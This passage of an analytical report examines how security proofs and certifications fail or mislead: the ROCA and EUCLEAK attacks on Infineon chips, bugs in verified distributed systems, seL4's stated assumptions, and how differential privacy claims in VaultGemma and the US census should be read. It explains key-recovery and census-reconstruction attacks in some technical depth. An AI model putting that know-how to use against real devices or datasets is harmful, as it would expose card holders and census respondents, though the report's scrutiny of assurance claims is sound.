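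Infineon's engineers designed the structure in the primes, most likely to speed up key generation on slow chips. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that the method, "Fast Prime", dates from 2000 and went into use about ten years later after thorough reviews. BSI certified it as part of the library, and the certification found no mathematical weakness, but that is weak evidence because few mathematicians had seen the design. Nemec and colleagues note that even for certification the library came only as compiled files, without source code, and they reconstructed the formula purely from keys that the chips had produced. The PKI Consortium (2017) recalls that the same researchers had publicly shown a year earlier that a public key can reveal which library made it, and that Infineon's keys looked odd.

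The researchers informed Infineon in February 2017, according to eeNews Europe's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, and the news became public in October. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) named the faulty version of the library, 1.02.013, but a cardholder cannot easily tell which version a card uses. The researchers also released a more useful tool, which checks whether $N$ leaves a remainder that is a power of 65537 when divided by $M$. The check takes microseconds and requires only the public key. A random 512-bit key has a 1 in $2^{154}$ chance of passing. With this test they found 447 affected keys among GitHub developers, 237 of them of a length that an attacker could factor.

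The largest known group of victims was in Estonia, where citizens use identity cards to sign documents, deal with the government and vote. Nemec and colleagues sampled about a tenth of the population's keys. More than half of those on ordinary cards were vulnerable, as were all of those issued to "e-residents", foreigners with an Estonian digital identity. Officials argued that nobody could steal an election this way because breaking a card would cost €80,000, or €60 billion for all 750,000 cards. According to blog.cr.yp.to (2017), the true cost was thousands of times lower. The published electricity figure already brings the average down to about $470 a card for an attacker with enough computers, and stealing a close election would not require breaking every card. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), officials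 had found no sign of misuse by then.

### EUCLEAK: missed by about 80 evaluations

After ROCA, Infineon's library next failed through a side channel, a type of weakness that chip laboratories specifically look for, whereas a defender of certification could call the ROCA flaw an unusual piece of number theory. The chip's radio emissions revealed how long the steps of a calculation took. Common Criteria grades resistance to attack on a scale called AVA_VAN, and its top grade, 5, is for attackers with a great deal of skill, time and equipment. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted secret keys from chips that had reached this grade.

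The chips were signing messages with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. To sign a message with hash $h$, the chip picks a secret number $k$ that it will use only once, derives a public number $r$ from it and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod N,$$

where $d$ is the long-term secret key and $N$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can turn the equation round and get the key:

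$$d = r^{-1}(k s - h) \bmod N .$$

So the chip must not reveal anything about $k$ while it calculates $k^{-1}$. Infineon's library used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainder, and the number of divisions depends on the number being inverted. With modulus 13, for example, inverting 6 takes one division to reach a remainder of 1, while inverting 5 takes three. Roche held a probe above the chip, recorded the timing of the steps and worked back to the number being inverted.

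To defend against this, Infineon's chip first multiplied $k$ by a random number, so that an eavesdropper would recover only the product. But the random number was so short that an attacker could try every possible value. Infineon's engineers evidently expected some leakage but underestimated how much protection they needed. The repair is to make the random number as long as the other numbers in the calculation.

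The equipment cost about €10,000, although Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope for some measurements. An attacker needs the device for a few minutes, has to open its case, and then needs about a day of computing, which better software could reduce to under an hour. Roche carried out the whole attack on a smart card and on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small USB device for logging in to websites. An attacker with a stolen YubiKey may also need the owner's password. Roche advises people to keep using the affected devices because they still protect against fake login pages much better than a password alone.

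Roche counts about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of these chips between 2010 and 2024, and just under 30 reviews of changes to certified versions. The evaluations used AVA_VAN grade 4 for the security chips in computers and grade 5 for the others. Unlike Roche, the laboratories had the source code. It is unclear why they missed the leak. Roche quotes an earlier paper that considered the extended Euclidean algorithm safe in this setting because nobody had published an attack on it, and evaluators may have reasoned the same way. If so, the 80 evaluations relied on the same belief and provide much less assurance than 80 independent checks would.

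Better disclosure of assumptions would not have helped buyers here, because the security claim covered attackers with physical access and was false. A certificate also gives buyers very little to judge it by. One from BSI for a family of Infineon chips lists eleven chip variants, an expiry date of 4 August 2030 and the level "EAL 5 augmented by" ten further codes. A specialist can look up the codes, but they describe how hard the evaluators worked and don't cover how the chip protects a number while inverting it.

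Roche reported the vulnerability to Infineon, Yubico (the maker of the YubiKey), BSI and its French counterpart on 19 April 2024, and published it on 3 September. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and shipped the new software from May. Nobody can update the software on a YubiKey, so older keys will stay vulnerable. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, Yubico planned to decide on replacements case by case, and early reports from customers described refusals.

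Infineon had a working patch in July, but NinjaLab, Roche's company, said that to its knowledge the patched library had not yet passed an evaluation. Buyers therefore had to choose between a certified product and a repaired one, as agencies do under FIPS 140-3. BSI later issued three new certificates for repaired chips. When heise online asked how customers would find out (*EUCLEAK*), a BSI spokesperson explained that the chips are parts in long supply chains, and that manufacturers who build them into products inform their own customers. Swissbit, another maker of login tokens, published such a notice in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024). A customer whose supplier issues no notice may never learn of the problem.

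### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

None of these products had a proof that covered its actual code. Some software, including seL4, has been formally verified, meaning that a machine-checked proof does cover its code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well this works in practice in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research projects that had produced verified software for keeping data consistent across several computers.

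Researchers found 16 bugs in systems with verified protocols. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, disk and network. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none.

The shim bugs were often mundane. In one system, the code that packed a user's request into a network message mishandled special characters, so a user could insert an extra command. Another system could lose consistency when the network delivered the same packet twice, as ordinary networks sometimes do. Its proof assumed that this never happened, but the shim did nothing to prevent it. The bugs in the verification tools are more worrying for a regulator, because one of them could cause an incorrect program to pass as verified.

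A list of a system's assumptions is also a good guide to what to test. The developers had generally said in their papers that they trusted the shim, so Fonseca and colleagues wrote a testing toolkit that focuses on the border between verified and unverified code. The toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, ran random programs through several compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. Every other compiler they tested had errors in the parts corresponding to those verified in CompCert.

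A more recent example is libcrux, a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs for several of its algorithms, including post-quantum ones. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reported that it computed wrong results on some ARM processors. These processors lack a special instruction for hashing, and the mistake was in an unproved, handwritten substitute for it. The proof assumed that the substitute behaved like the real instruction. Running the library on an affected processor would have exposed the error, but further proofs that relied on the substitute would not have.

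### The assumptions behind seL4

The developers of seL4, a verified microkernel, publish the assumptions behind its proofs, whereas outsiders had to work out the assumptions behind the other systems. Their page *What the Proofs Assume* is short, and most of the assumptions it lists imply a task that someone must carry out.

| Item | What the proof takes for granted | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
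| Assembly code | The small amount of low-level code for entering and leaving the kernel is correct | Kernel developers, by review and testing |
| Boot code | The kernel starts in the right state | Kernel developers |
| Hardware | The processor follows its specification, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it | Whoever chooses and installs the hardware |
| Caches and address translation | The low-level code manages them correctly | Kernel developers |
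| Virtual memory | The developers wrote down all the conditions for the kernel's own use of memory | Expert reviewers |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory on their own are off, trusted or confined by extra hardware | Whoever builds the product |
| Timing | Secrets leak only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing | Whoever needs secrecy |

The item on direct memory access is probably the most useful to a buyer. Network cards and disk controllers commonly write to memory without going through the processor. An integrator who adds such a card with an ordinary driver can give an attacker a way around the kernel without changing any verified code. The product would then lack the proved property, even though the seL4 proof would still check. An inspector who has read the list can ask to see how the product restricts its devices' access to memory.

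The list openly includes timing as a gap in the proof of confidentiality. In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that use timing to read data the processor is supposed to keep separate. Readers of the list already knew that the proof did not protect against such attacks. EUCLEAK was also a timing leak, but the certification grade of the affected chips had indicated to buyers that they were protected.

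The item on virtual memory is unusual because the developers explain that this part of the argument depends on their having thought of every necessary condition, and that the proof checker does not force them to be complete. A regulator could use that statement to decide where to pay for a second opinion.

seL4's list of assumptions is written for engineers and includes only what its developers thought of. It covers only the kernel, so a company that builds a medical device on seL4 has to write its own list for the rest of the device. The list for a proof about an AI system acting in the world would be much longer.

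### How the assumptions got lost

That last limit made KRACK possible. The proof by He and colleagues did not model key installation, so even a perfect account of its assumptions would probably have omitted it. Examining the assembled product, especially where one proved part hands over to another, offered the best chance of finding such a gap. A regulator can require an examination by people who took no part in the proof, and can ask them to try ordinary cases first, such as a message that arrives twice.

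The assumption that failed in ROCA is a standard textbook one, that an attacker cannot predict the primes. Infineon knew how its primes differed from random ones, but the certificate gave buyers only a product name and an evaluation level, from which they could not have learned this. If it had also given the formula for the primes, or just the number of candidates the library chose from, outside mathematicians could have started work years earlier. Secrecy did not prevent the attack, since the researchers succeeded without being given the formula, though makers will still object that such disclosure gives away trade secrets and helps attackers.

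The seL4 developers documented their assumptions, but a buyer may not read them. To prevent this, a regulator can make each assumption a condition of approval, with a named person who must provide evidence for it. For a product built on seL4, the integrator would have to show that every device with direct memory access is off, trusted or confined before the regulator accepts the proof, and show it again whenever somebody adds a device.

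## Differential privacy claims and the NIST guidelines for judging them

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result, such as a table of statistics or a trained AI model, can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006. Google and Apple have used it to collect usage statistics, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, before a ban in 2026.

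Older methods of anonymising data depend on a guess about what an attacker already knows. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney took medical records without names, matched them to voter lists by sex, postcode and date of birth, and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. A differential privacy proof holds whatever other data or computing power the attacker has. Unlike the proofs behind encryption, it doesn't rely on a conjecture that certain problems are hard to solve, so it cannot suddenly collapse as SIKE did. But a claim of differential privacy comes with numbers and conditions that are easy to misread, and NIST has published a guide to interpreting them.

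### The definition

Suppose a clinic has a dataset $D$, and $D'$ is the same dataset without Ann's data. A program $M$ that adds random noise to its results is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets (in either order) and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

When $\delta$ is zero, the number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much Ann's data can change the chance of any result. Seeing the result can multiply an employer's odds that Ann is in the dataset by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the employer first thinks the chance is 50%, it can rise to at most 52.5% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% with $\varepsilon = 1$, and 99.75% with $\varepsilon = 6$.

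To publish the number of patients with a disease, the clinic can add noise from a Laplace distribution to the true count $n$. The probability density of the published number at $x$ is then proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|x-n|}$. Ann changes $n$ by at most 1, so she changes the distance $|x-n|$ by at most 1 and the density by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. The noise is smaller than about $3/\varepsilon$ 95% of the time, which is 3 patients for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 30 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The noise has the same distribution whether the true count is 20 or 20 million.

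If the clinic answers the same question ten times with fresh noise, an attacker can average the answers and cancel much of the noise. The total $\varepsilon$ therefore grows with each answer. Each answer at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can multiply the odds by up to $e^{0.1}$, so ten can multiply them by up to $(e^{0.1})^{10} = e^{1}$, which gives a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. Organisations often set a maximum total, called a privacy budget, and have to refuse further questions once they have reached it.

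The other number, $\delta$ (delta), allows for rare exceptions. A program that publishes each person's complete record with probability $\delta$, and otherwise nothing, satisfies the definition. With a million people and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, it would expose about ten complete records, so $\delta$ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. Most practical methods add noise from a bell curve and never fail in this all-or-nothing way. They need a $\delta$ only because large privacy losses are extremely unlikely rather than impossible. A reader cannot tell from one pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ values which kind of method produced it. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) notes that a single pair with a positive $\delta$ does not rule out catastrophic failure.

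### What the definition leaves out

Suppose a differentially private study finds that smokers have a high risk of some disease, and an insurer raises Ann's premium because she smokes. The study has harmed Ann, but it would have found the same thing without her data, so the guarantee still holds. Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of being in the dataset, but not from conclusions about them that the rest of the data would support.

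A stronger definition would not solve this, because no method can prevent all such inferences and still let researchers learn anything about populations. A regulator can only make sure the claim is worded accurately, since a patient who hears "provably private" may well expect the insurer to learn nothing.

The guarantee also covers only the results that went through the noisy program. If the clinic publishes an exact table from the same records, the noise in its other tables does not protect the people in the exact table.

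### NIST's pyramid

NIST wrote Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), as directed by a 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST, a vendor might promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone, and the guidelines should help organisations think more consistently about such claims.

The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, where each part depends on those below it, and list the hazards at each level. Near and Darais (2023) worked through these hazards in the draft. Gary Howarth, a co-author of the final version, said later changes made the language more precise.

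The parameter $\varepsilon$ is at the top. The draft reports a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that the higher values do not always protect people in practice. How to choose $\varepsilon$ is still a research question, so a regulator who wants to set a maximum has no agreed figure to adopt.

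The privacy unit sits below it and defines what the guarantee protects as one item. Near and Darais consider it more important than $\varepsilon$ in many ways. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the noise hides whether that customer bought 610 or 609, but may still reveal whether they bought more than 200 or fewer than 30. In taxi records, a unit of one trip hides each trip but may reveal where a regular passenger lives. A unit of one day similarly fails to protect habits that repeat every day. The draft recommends the whole person as the default unit.

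The next level concerns the algorithm, its accuracy and its biases. A program that lists sales by month but leaves out months without sales reveals, without any noise, that those months had zero sales. Adding the same amount of noise to every count makes the counts for small groups proportionally less accurate. In one US census district in Massachusetts, with $\varepsilon = 1$, the margin of error for the American Indian population was larger than that population. Some publishers change negative counts to zero so that the table looks normal, which on average makes small groups appear larger than they are. This inaccuracy and bias don't weaken anyone's privacy, but they can make the statistics unfit for their purpose.

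A differential privacy guarantee also depends on assumptions about who is trustworthy. In the *central model*, an organisation collects the raw data and adds noise only to the results. In the *local model*, each person's device adds noise before it sends anything, so people need not trust the organisation, but this requires much more noise. Apple uses the local model to estimate how popular different emojis are, and the results are useful only for the most popular ones. A company can truthfully call either system differentially private, but in the central model a dishonest employee or a hacker can still read all the raw data.

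The implementation can also leak information. Computers round numbers, so a small amount of noise may vanish when a program adds it to a very large number. An analyst who can write queries might write one that runs slowly only if Joe is in the data, then time it to learn whether he is. Near and Darais advise developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own. The guarantee is meaningless if someone steals the raw data, so the pyramid also includes security and access control. Its bottom layer is the decision whether to collect the data at all, and not collecting it is often the safest choice.

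The top two levels fit on a label, but the rest require someone to inspect the system. The pyramid resembles seL4's list of assumptions in this respect, but a public body wrote it for all products of this kind, so a vendor cannot quietly leave out an inconvenient item.

### Why ε = 8 can be more private than ε = 6

Most methods that use bell-curve noise do not have one $\varepsilon$. They have a curve of pairs, with a larger $\varepsilon$ for every smaller $\delta$, and the publisher picks a point on it. One common way of measuring privacy loss uses a parameter $\rho$, which converts by the formula

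$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

For $\rho = 0.1$, this conversion gives $\varepsilon = 1.45$ at $\delta = 10^{-2}$ and $\varepsilon = 4.39$ at $\delta = 10^{-20}$, though the system and its noise are the same. A vendor can make the guarantee look stronger by reporting only the first figure, so Near and Darais ask publishers to state the original parameter as well, so that others can redo the conversion.

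The same effect can reverse a comparison. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, compare a bell-curve method that has $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ with one that has $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The first is more private, and its $\varepsilon$ is higher only because its $\delta$ is ten thousand times smaller. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, its $\varepsilon$ would be about 5.7.

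They propose reporting a single number, $\mu$, instead. Imagine that an attacker sees one number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The centre of the curve is at 0 if Ann's data were not used and at $\mu$ if they were, and the attacker has to guess which. A system has privacy level $\mu$ if attacking it is at least as hard as this game. If the attacker accepts a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the chance of correctly detecting Ann is at most

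$$1 - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$. With false alarms in 1% of cases, the attacker can detect Ann at most 3.4% of the time for $\mu = 0.5$, 9.2% for $\mu = 1$ and 37% for $\mu = 2$. The method with $\varepsilon = 8$ has $\mu = 1.26$ and the one with $\varepsilon = 6$ has $\mu = 1.31$, so the limits are about 14.3% and 15.5%. The gap is small, but a buyer who went by $\varepsilon$ would have chosen the wrong product.

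A single pair can also make a system look much worse than it is. For an image classifier trained with $\varepsilon = 8$, the pair alone can't rule out an attack that detects 99.95% of the people in the data with 10% false alarms. The full curve shows that no attack can detect more than 61% at that false alarm rate. Gomez and colleagues calculate the smallest $\mu$ whose guarantee holds across the whole curve and measure how closely it fits. If their measure of misfit is below 0.01, $\mu$ overstates an attacker's advantage over guessing by at most two percentage points.

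The proposal does not work for methods that have only a proof of one $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair, because such a proof gives no finite $\mu$. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* argues that $\mu$ can be a loose bound when the noise isn't bell-shaped, and that people cannot compare it directly with the $\varepsilon$ values they know. Publishing the full curve avoids both problems, but most readers would find the curve hard to interpret. A regulator could ask for both, with the curve in the technical file and $\mu$ on the label wherever it fits the curve closely.

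### What people understand, and the case for a certificate

Better numbers help only readers who understand them. Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people in 2021 about differential privacy and the descriptions of it in circulation. Respondents cared about the leaks that differential privacy prevents and were more willing to share data when those leaks were less likely. But the descriptions set their expectations haphazardly, so some readers would expect protection that a particular system did not provide.

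Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues tested ways to explain $\varepsilon$ in *What Are the Chances?* (2023), an experiment with 963 people who read about an imagined request for their data. Two of the explanations gave the odds of an unwelcome outcome with and without the person's data, one in words and one in a picture. Another showed examples of noisy results. The researchers measured whether people understood the risk, whether they felt they understood it, and how confident they were about deciding. Explanations with odds worked better than the sample results, and better than a typical existing description that did not mention $\varepsilon$. People who learned about $\varepsilon$ were also less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker. The decisions were imaginary and the participants were members of the public, so the results may not carry over to officials who compare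 products. Still, stating odds takes a vendor almost no effort, and a regulator could require it.

Specialists want much more information than that. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports interviews with 12 experts about what a privacy label should contain. Their answers fell into nine categories, including the privacy unit, the kind of noise, the trust model and the results of attack tests, so few members of the public would read such a label.

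Near and Darais argued that, because these guarantees are so difficult to explain to non-experts, a thorough certification process would provide a valuable signal that a system is robust without requiring people to understand the details. They wanted a standard that prescribes a setting or solution for every hazard in the pyramid, and offered the guidelines as a first step towards one. Without such a standard, they warned, weak guarantees can become "privacy theater", measures that only appear to protect people.

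The argument is good for the lower levels of the pyramid. A laboratory can check rounding, timing and access controls much as it checks a cryptographic module, and ordinary buyers could not. The argument is weaker for $\varepsilon$ and the privacy unit, because more privacy means less accurate results, and the right balance for emoji statistics may be wrong for medical research. Howarth said there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". A certificate that showed only a pass mark would hide this choice, so certificates should at least state the numbers and the unit.

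Some organisations do not disclose both the parameters and the privacy unit of their differential privacy projects. The blogger Ted puts these projects at the end of *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, separate from the main list. In *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed a public register of real systems, which NIST would host. The software project OpenDP launched a version in 2025, and according to its *References and resources*, the group was still revising the proposal in March 2026. A register does not verify claims, but it would let a regulator see what comparable organisations have achieved.

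### VaultGemma: what counts as one item in a language model?

Choosing a privacy unit is hardest for text, images and video. If one person's email describes another person, it is unclear whose privacy is at stake. Near and Darais say that a meaningful unit may be impossible to define, but developers of language models still have to choose one.

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes it as the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Developers often apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model that has already been trained, which leaves the much larger original training text unprotected.

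At each step of the training method, DP-SGD, the program takes a random batch of text sequences and calculates how each one would change the model. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds up the changes, and adds bell-curve noise large enough to mask the effect of any single sequence. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each.

The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, and the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps two pages of English. Google packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also included some documents up to seven times, though most sources fewer than three times, and each copy counts as a separate item under the guarantee.

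So the guarantee limits what the model reveals about any one sequence. If a fact about Ann appears in $k$ sequences, an attacker gains from all of them, because each pushes the model in the same direction while the noise stays the same. Applying the definition $k$ times, removing one sequence each time, gives the limits

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big).$$

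| Sequences that contain the fact | $\varepsilon_k$ | Largest change in an attacker's odds, ignoring $\delta_k$ | $\delta_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times | $9.2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 3 | 6 | 403 times | $6.9 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion times | above 1 |

A $\delta$ above 1 imposes no limit, so by this calculation the published pair gives no guarantee about a fact that appears in 13 sequences. A calculation from the full curve might give better limits, and the model may in practice reveal far less than the limits allow. But a home address on a dozen web pages, or in a single document that Google included seven times, has much weaker protection than "$\varepsilon \le 2$" suggests. Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way for public facts and for private ones such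 as Ann's address. For public facts this is desirable, because a model that could not learn from repetition would not learn that Paris is in France.

If Google used the whole dataset, its 13 trillion tokens would make about 12.7 billion sequences, and $\delta$ is slightly larger than one divided by that number. The NIST draft advises making $\delta$ much smaller than that. DP-SGD does not publish whole sequences at random, so this is mainly a weakness in the reported $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair. Reporting $\mu$ instead might not be a simple fix. Gomez and colleagues expect a good fit when the noise setting is at least 2, and VaultGemma's was 0.61, so someone would have to check the fit.

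Google also tested VaultGemma directly. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of the training text and checked whether the model continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly. It found no memorised text, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some. This is encouraging, but the test detects only copying and would miss a model that reveals Ann's address in different words. Even for copying, finding nothing in a million random samples would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in a million, so up to about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences could still be memorised.

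Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma considerably less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, while Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, scored 39.8%. The slightly larger GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6.0%. *VaultGemma* puts the model's overall usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier.

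To protect whole people instead of sequences, a developer would need to know which text is about whom, and nobody knows this for the web. A hospital that trains a model on its own records does know, at least for the patient named on each file. It could group the notes by patient, limit how many each patient contributes, and add enough noise to hide any patient's entire file. A regulator could reasonably insist on this patient-level protection for medical records, even though the resulting $\varepsilon$ would probably look worse than VaultGemma's.

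## Differential privacy in the US census, adopted in 2020 and banned in 2026

The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to its 2020 results. Repetition weakens VaultGemma's guarantee, but each resident has exactly one census record, so the bureau could protect everything the census recorded about a person. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned the method.

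### Reconstructing the 2010 census

Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that could let readers identify a particular person's or business's answers. Employees who break the confidentiality rules can go to prison. The law does not specify how the Bureau should prevent identification, or how small the risk has to be.

According to Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Census Bureau relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010, exchanging the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the swapping rate secret, so outsiders could not calculate how much protection or error the swaps added.

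Swapping leaves most records unchanged, and published tables can reveal them. Each figure works like an equation. For example, if a block has three residents with a mean age of 40, their ages must add up to 120. Enough such equations may leave only one possible list of residents.

The Bureau published more than 150 billion figures about the 309 million people in the 2010 census. To find out how much confidential information these revealed, its researchers simulated an attack. They took about 6.2 billion of the figures and used a computer to find lists of residents consistent with them, giving each person's sex, age, race, ethnicity and census block (the smallest area in the statistics, often a single city block). To find names, they searched commercial databases for people of the same sex and age on the same block. Finally, they compared the results with the confidential records, which a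 real attacker could not do.

The reconstructed list matched the confidential one exactly for 46% of people, and for 71% if an age could be off by a year. The databases supplied names for 138 million records, and 52 million of these matches were correct, which is 17% of the population. An attacker with names and addresses as good as the Bureau's own could have identified 179 million people.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected that the experiment had no control group. On a block with many residents, a random guess such as "woman, 34" will often match somebody. In their simulation, 52.6% of randomly generated people matched a resident in age and sex. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity for everyone would be right 77.8% of the time. Guessing alone would therefore match about $0.526 \times 0.778 = 41\%$ of people on age, sex, race and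 ethnicity, nearly as many as the Bureau's 46%.

John Abowd, the chief scientist who had led the move to differential privacy, replied with colleagues in a 2023 paper. They grouped ages into 38 ranges and showed that the reconstruction is perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can verify this from published tables alone, whereas someone who guesses never knows which guesses are right. Guessing the most common race or ethnicity on a block always fails for people who differ from it, but in the perfectly reconstructed blocks the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. This answers the objection for the people who most need protection, although Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the 46% figure proves little by itself.

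### What an ε of 17.14 means

For the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau raised $\varepsilon$ twice after users had examined test versions.

| Version | $\varepsilon$ for persons | Largest change in an attacker's odds | $\varepsilon$ for housing units | Largest change in an attacker's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tests | 4.0 | 55 times | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
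| Test of April 2021 | 10.3 | 30,000 times | 1.9 | 6.7 times |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 28 million times | 2.47 | 12 times |

Under the final setting, which had $\delta = 10^{-10}$, an attacker who started with odds of one in 28 million of being right about some fact in Ann's record could end up at even odds, so the guarantee is close to worthless to her. It also does not cover state populations or the number of housing units in each block, which the Bureau published without noise.

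Defenders still judged the release protective, and they had good reasons. One is that this pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ exaggerates the risk. The Bureau's underlying parameter for persons was $\rho = 2.56$. If its noise were an exact bell curve, this would correspond to

$$\mu = \sqrt{2\rho} \approx 2.26 .$$

An attacker who accepts false alarms in 1% of cases could then detect a given difference in Ann's record at most 47% of the time. That is weak protection, but far from the near-certainty that a factor of 28 million suggests.

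The Bureau also allocated most of the budget to larger areas, where each person is one of thousands. Only 165 parts in 4,099, about 4%, went to statistics for single blocks. The same calculation gives $\mu \approx 0.45$ and a detection limit of 3% for an attacker who uses only those statistics. The limit of 47% applies to an attacker who combines the noisy statistics at every level and already knows everybody else's record. Few real attackers know that much. Abowd and colleagues ran their reconstruction attack against the new system and found that the system defended against it. The Bureau had never been able to prove any limit for swapping, even one as weak as a factor of 28 million.

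The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, chose the final parameters. The Bureau worked largely backwards from an accuracy target. It wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within five percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, even in areas with only about 500 people, because courts need such figures in voting rights cases. Harvard researchers had also found that an earlier version tended to undercount racially mixed areas. Desfontaines argues that the Bureau adopted differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than any other method that stopped the attack, and that it set the parameters to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection.

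### Alabama v. Department of Commerce

In March 2021 Alabama, one of its members of Congress and two voters sued to stop the new system. They argued that federal law entitles states to real counts of their population, and that deliberately altered counts would distort voting districts. In June three federal judges refused to block the system, in large part because the Bureau had not yet released the data and any harm was still speculative. Alabama later dropped the case, so no court decided whether the noise was lawful. States across the country drew their districts from the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

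America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, brought another challenge in 2025, seeking new 2020 results, although the state populations contain no noise. The government opposed the suit in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, and a court ruled that the suit came too late. The group has refiled. The case concerns the methods used in 2020, and by June 2026 the department had itself banned the disputed noise from future statistics.

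### The order of 4 June 2026

Department Administrative Order 216-26, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its "primary objective" is to give the public accurate and objective information. It ranks three families of methods. The table uses an invented example, a village with three residents aged 85 or over.

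| Method | What readers might see | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening (rounding, grouping, ranges) | "41 people aged 65 or over" | Preferred |
| Suppression | A blank | Last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat the product's accuracy or usability |
| Noise infusion | "5 people aged 85 or over" | Forbidden |

The order also bars any interpretation of it that conflicts with any law, so the duty in Title 13 remains. Before each release, the agency's director and the department's lawyers must evaluate the laws that apply to that product.

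The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values. The Bureau's review board reads this to include swapping, and synthetic data if they are a product's final protection. But Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, notes that probabilistic rounding remains available for some products outside the 2030 census. Whether a method counts as coarsening or noise therefore depends partly on what it is called, since such rounding might turn a count of 7 into 5 or 10 at random, which is the same as adding −2 or +3.

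### The case for the order

The department's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. The village of Monowi, Nebraska, is a good example. The 2020 census reported two inhabitants, but Elsie Eiler lived there alone. She knew the figure was wrong, and a proof about privacy loss was unlikely to give her confidence in it.

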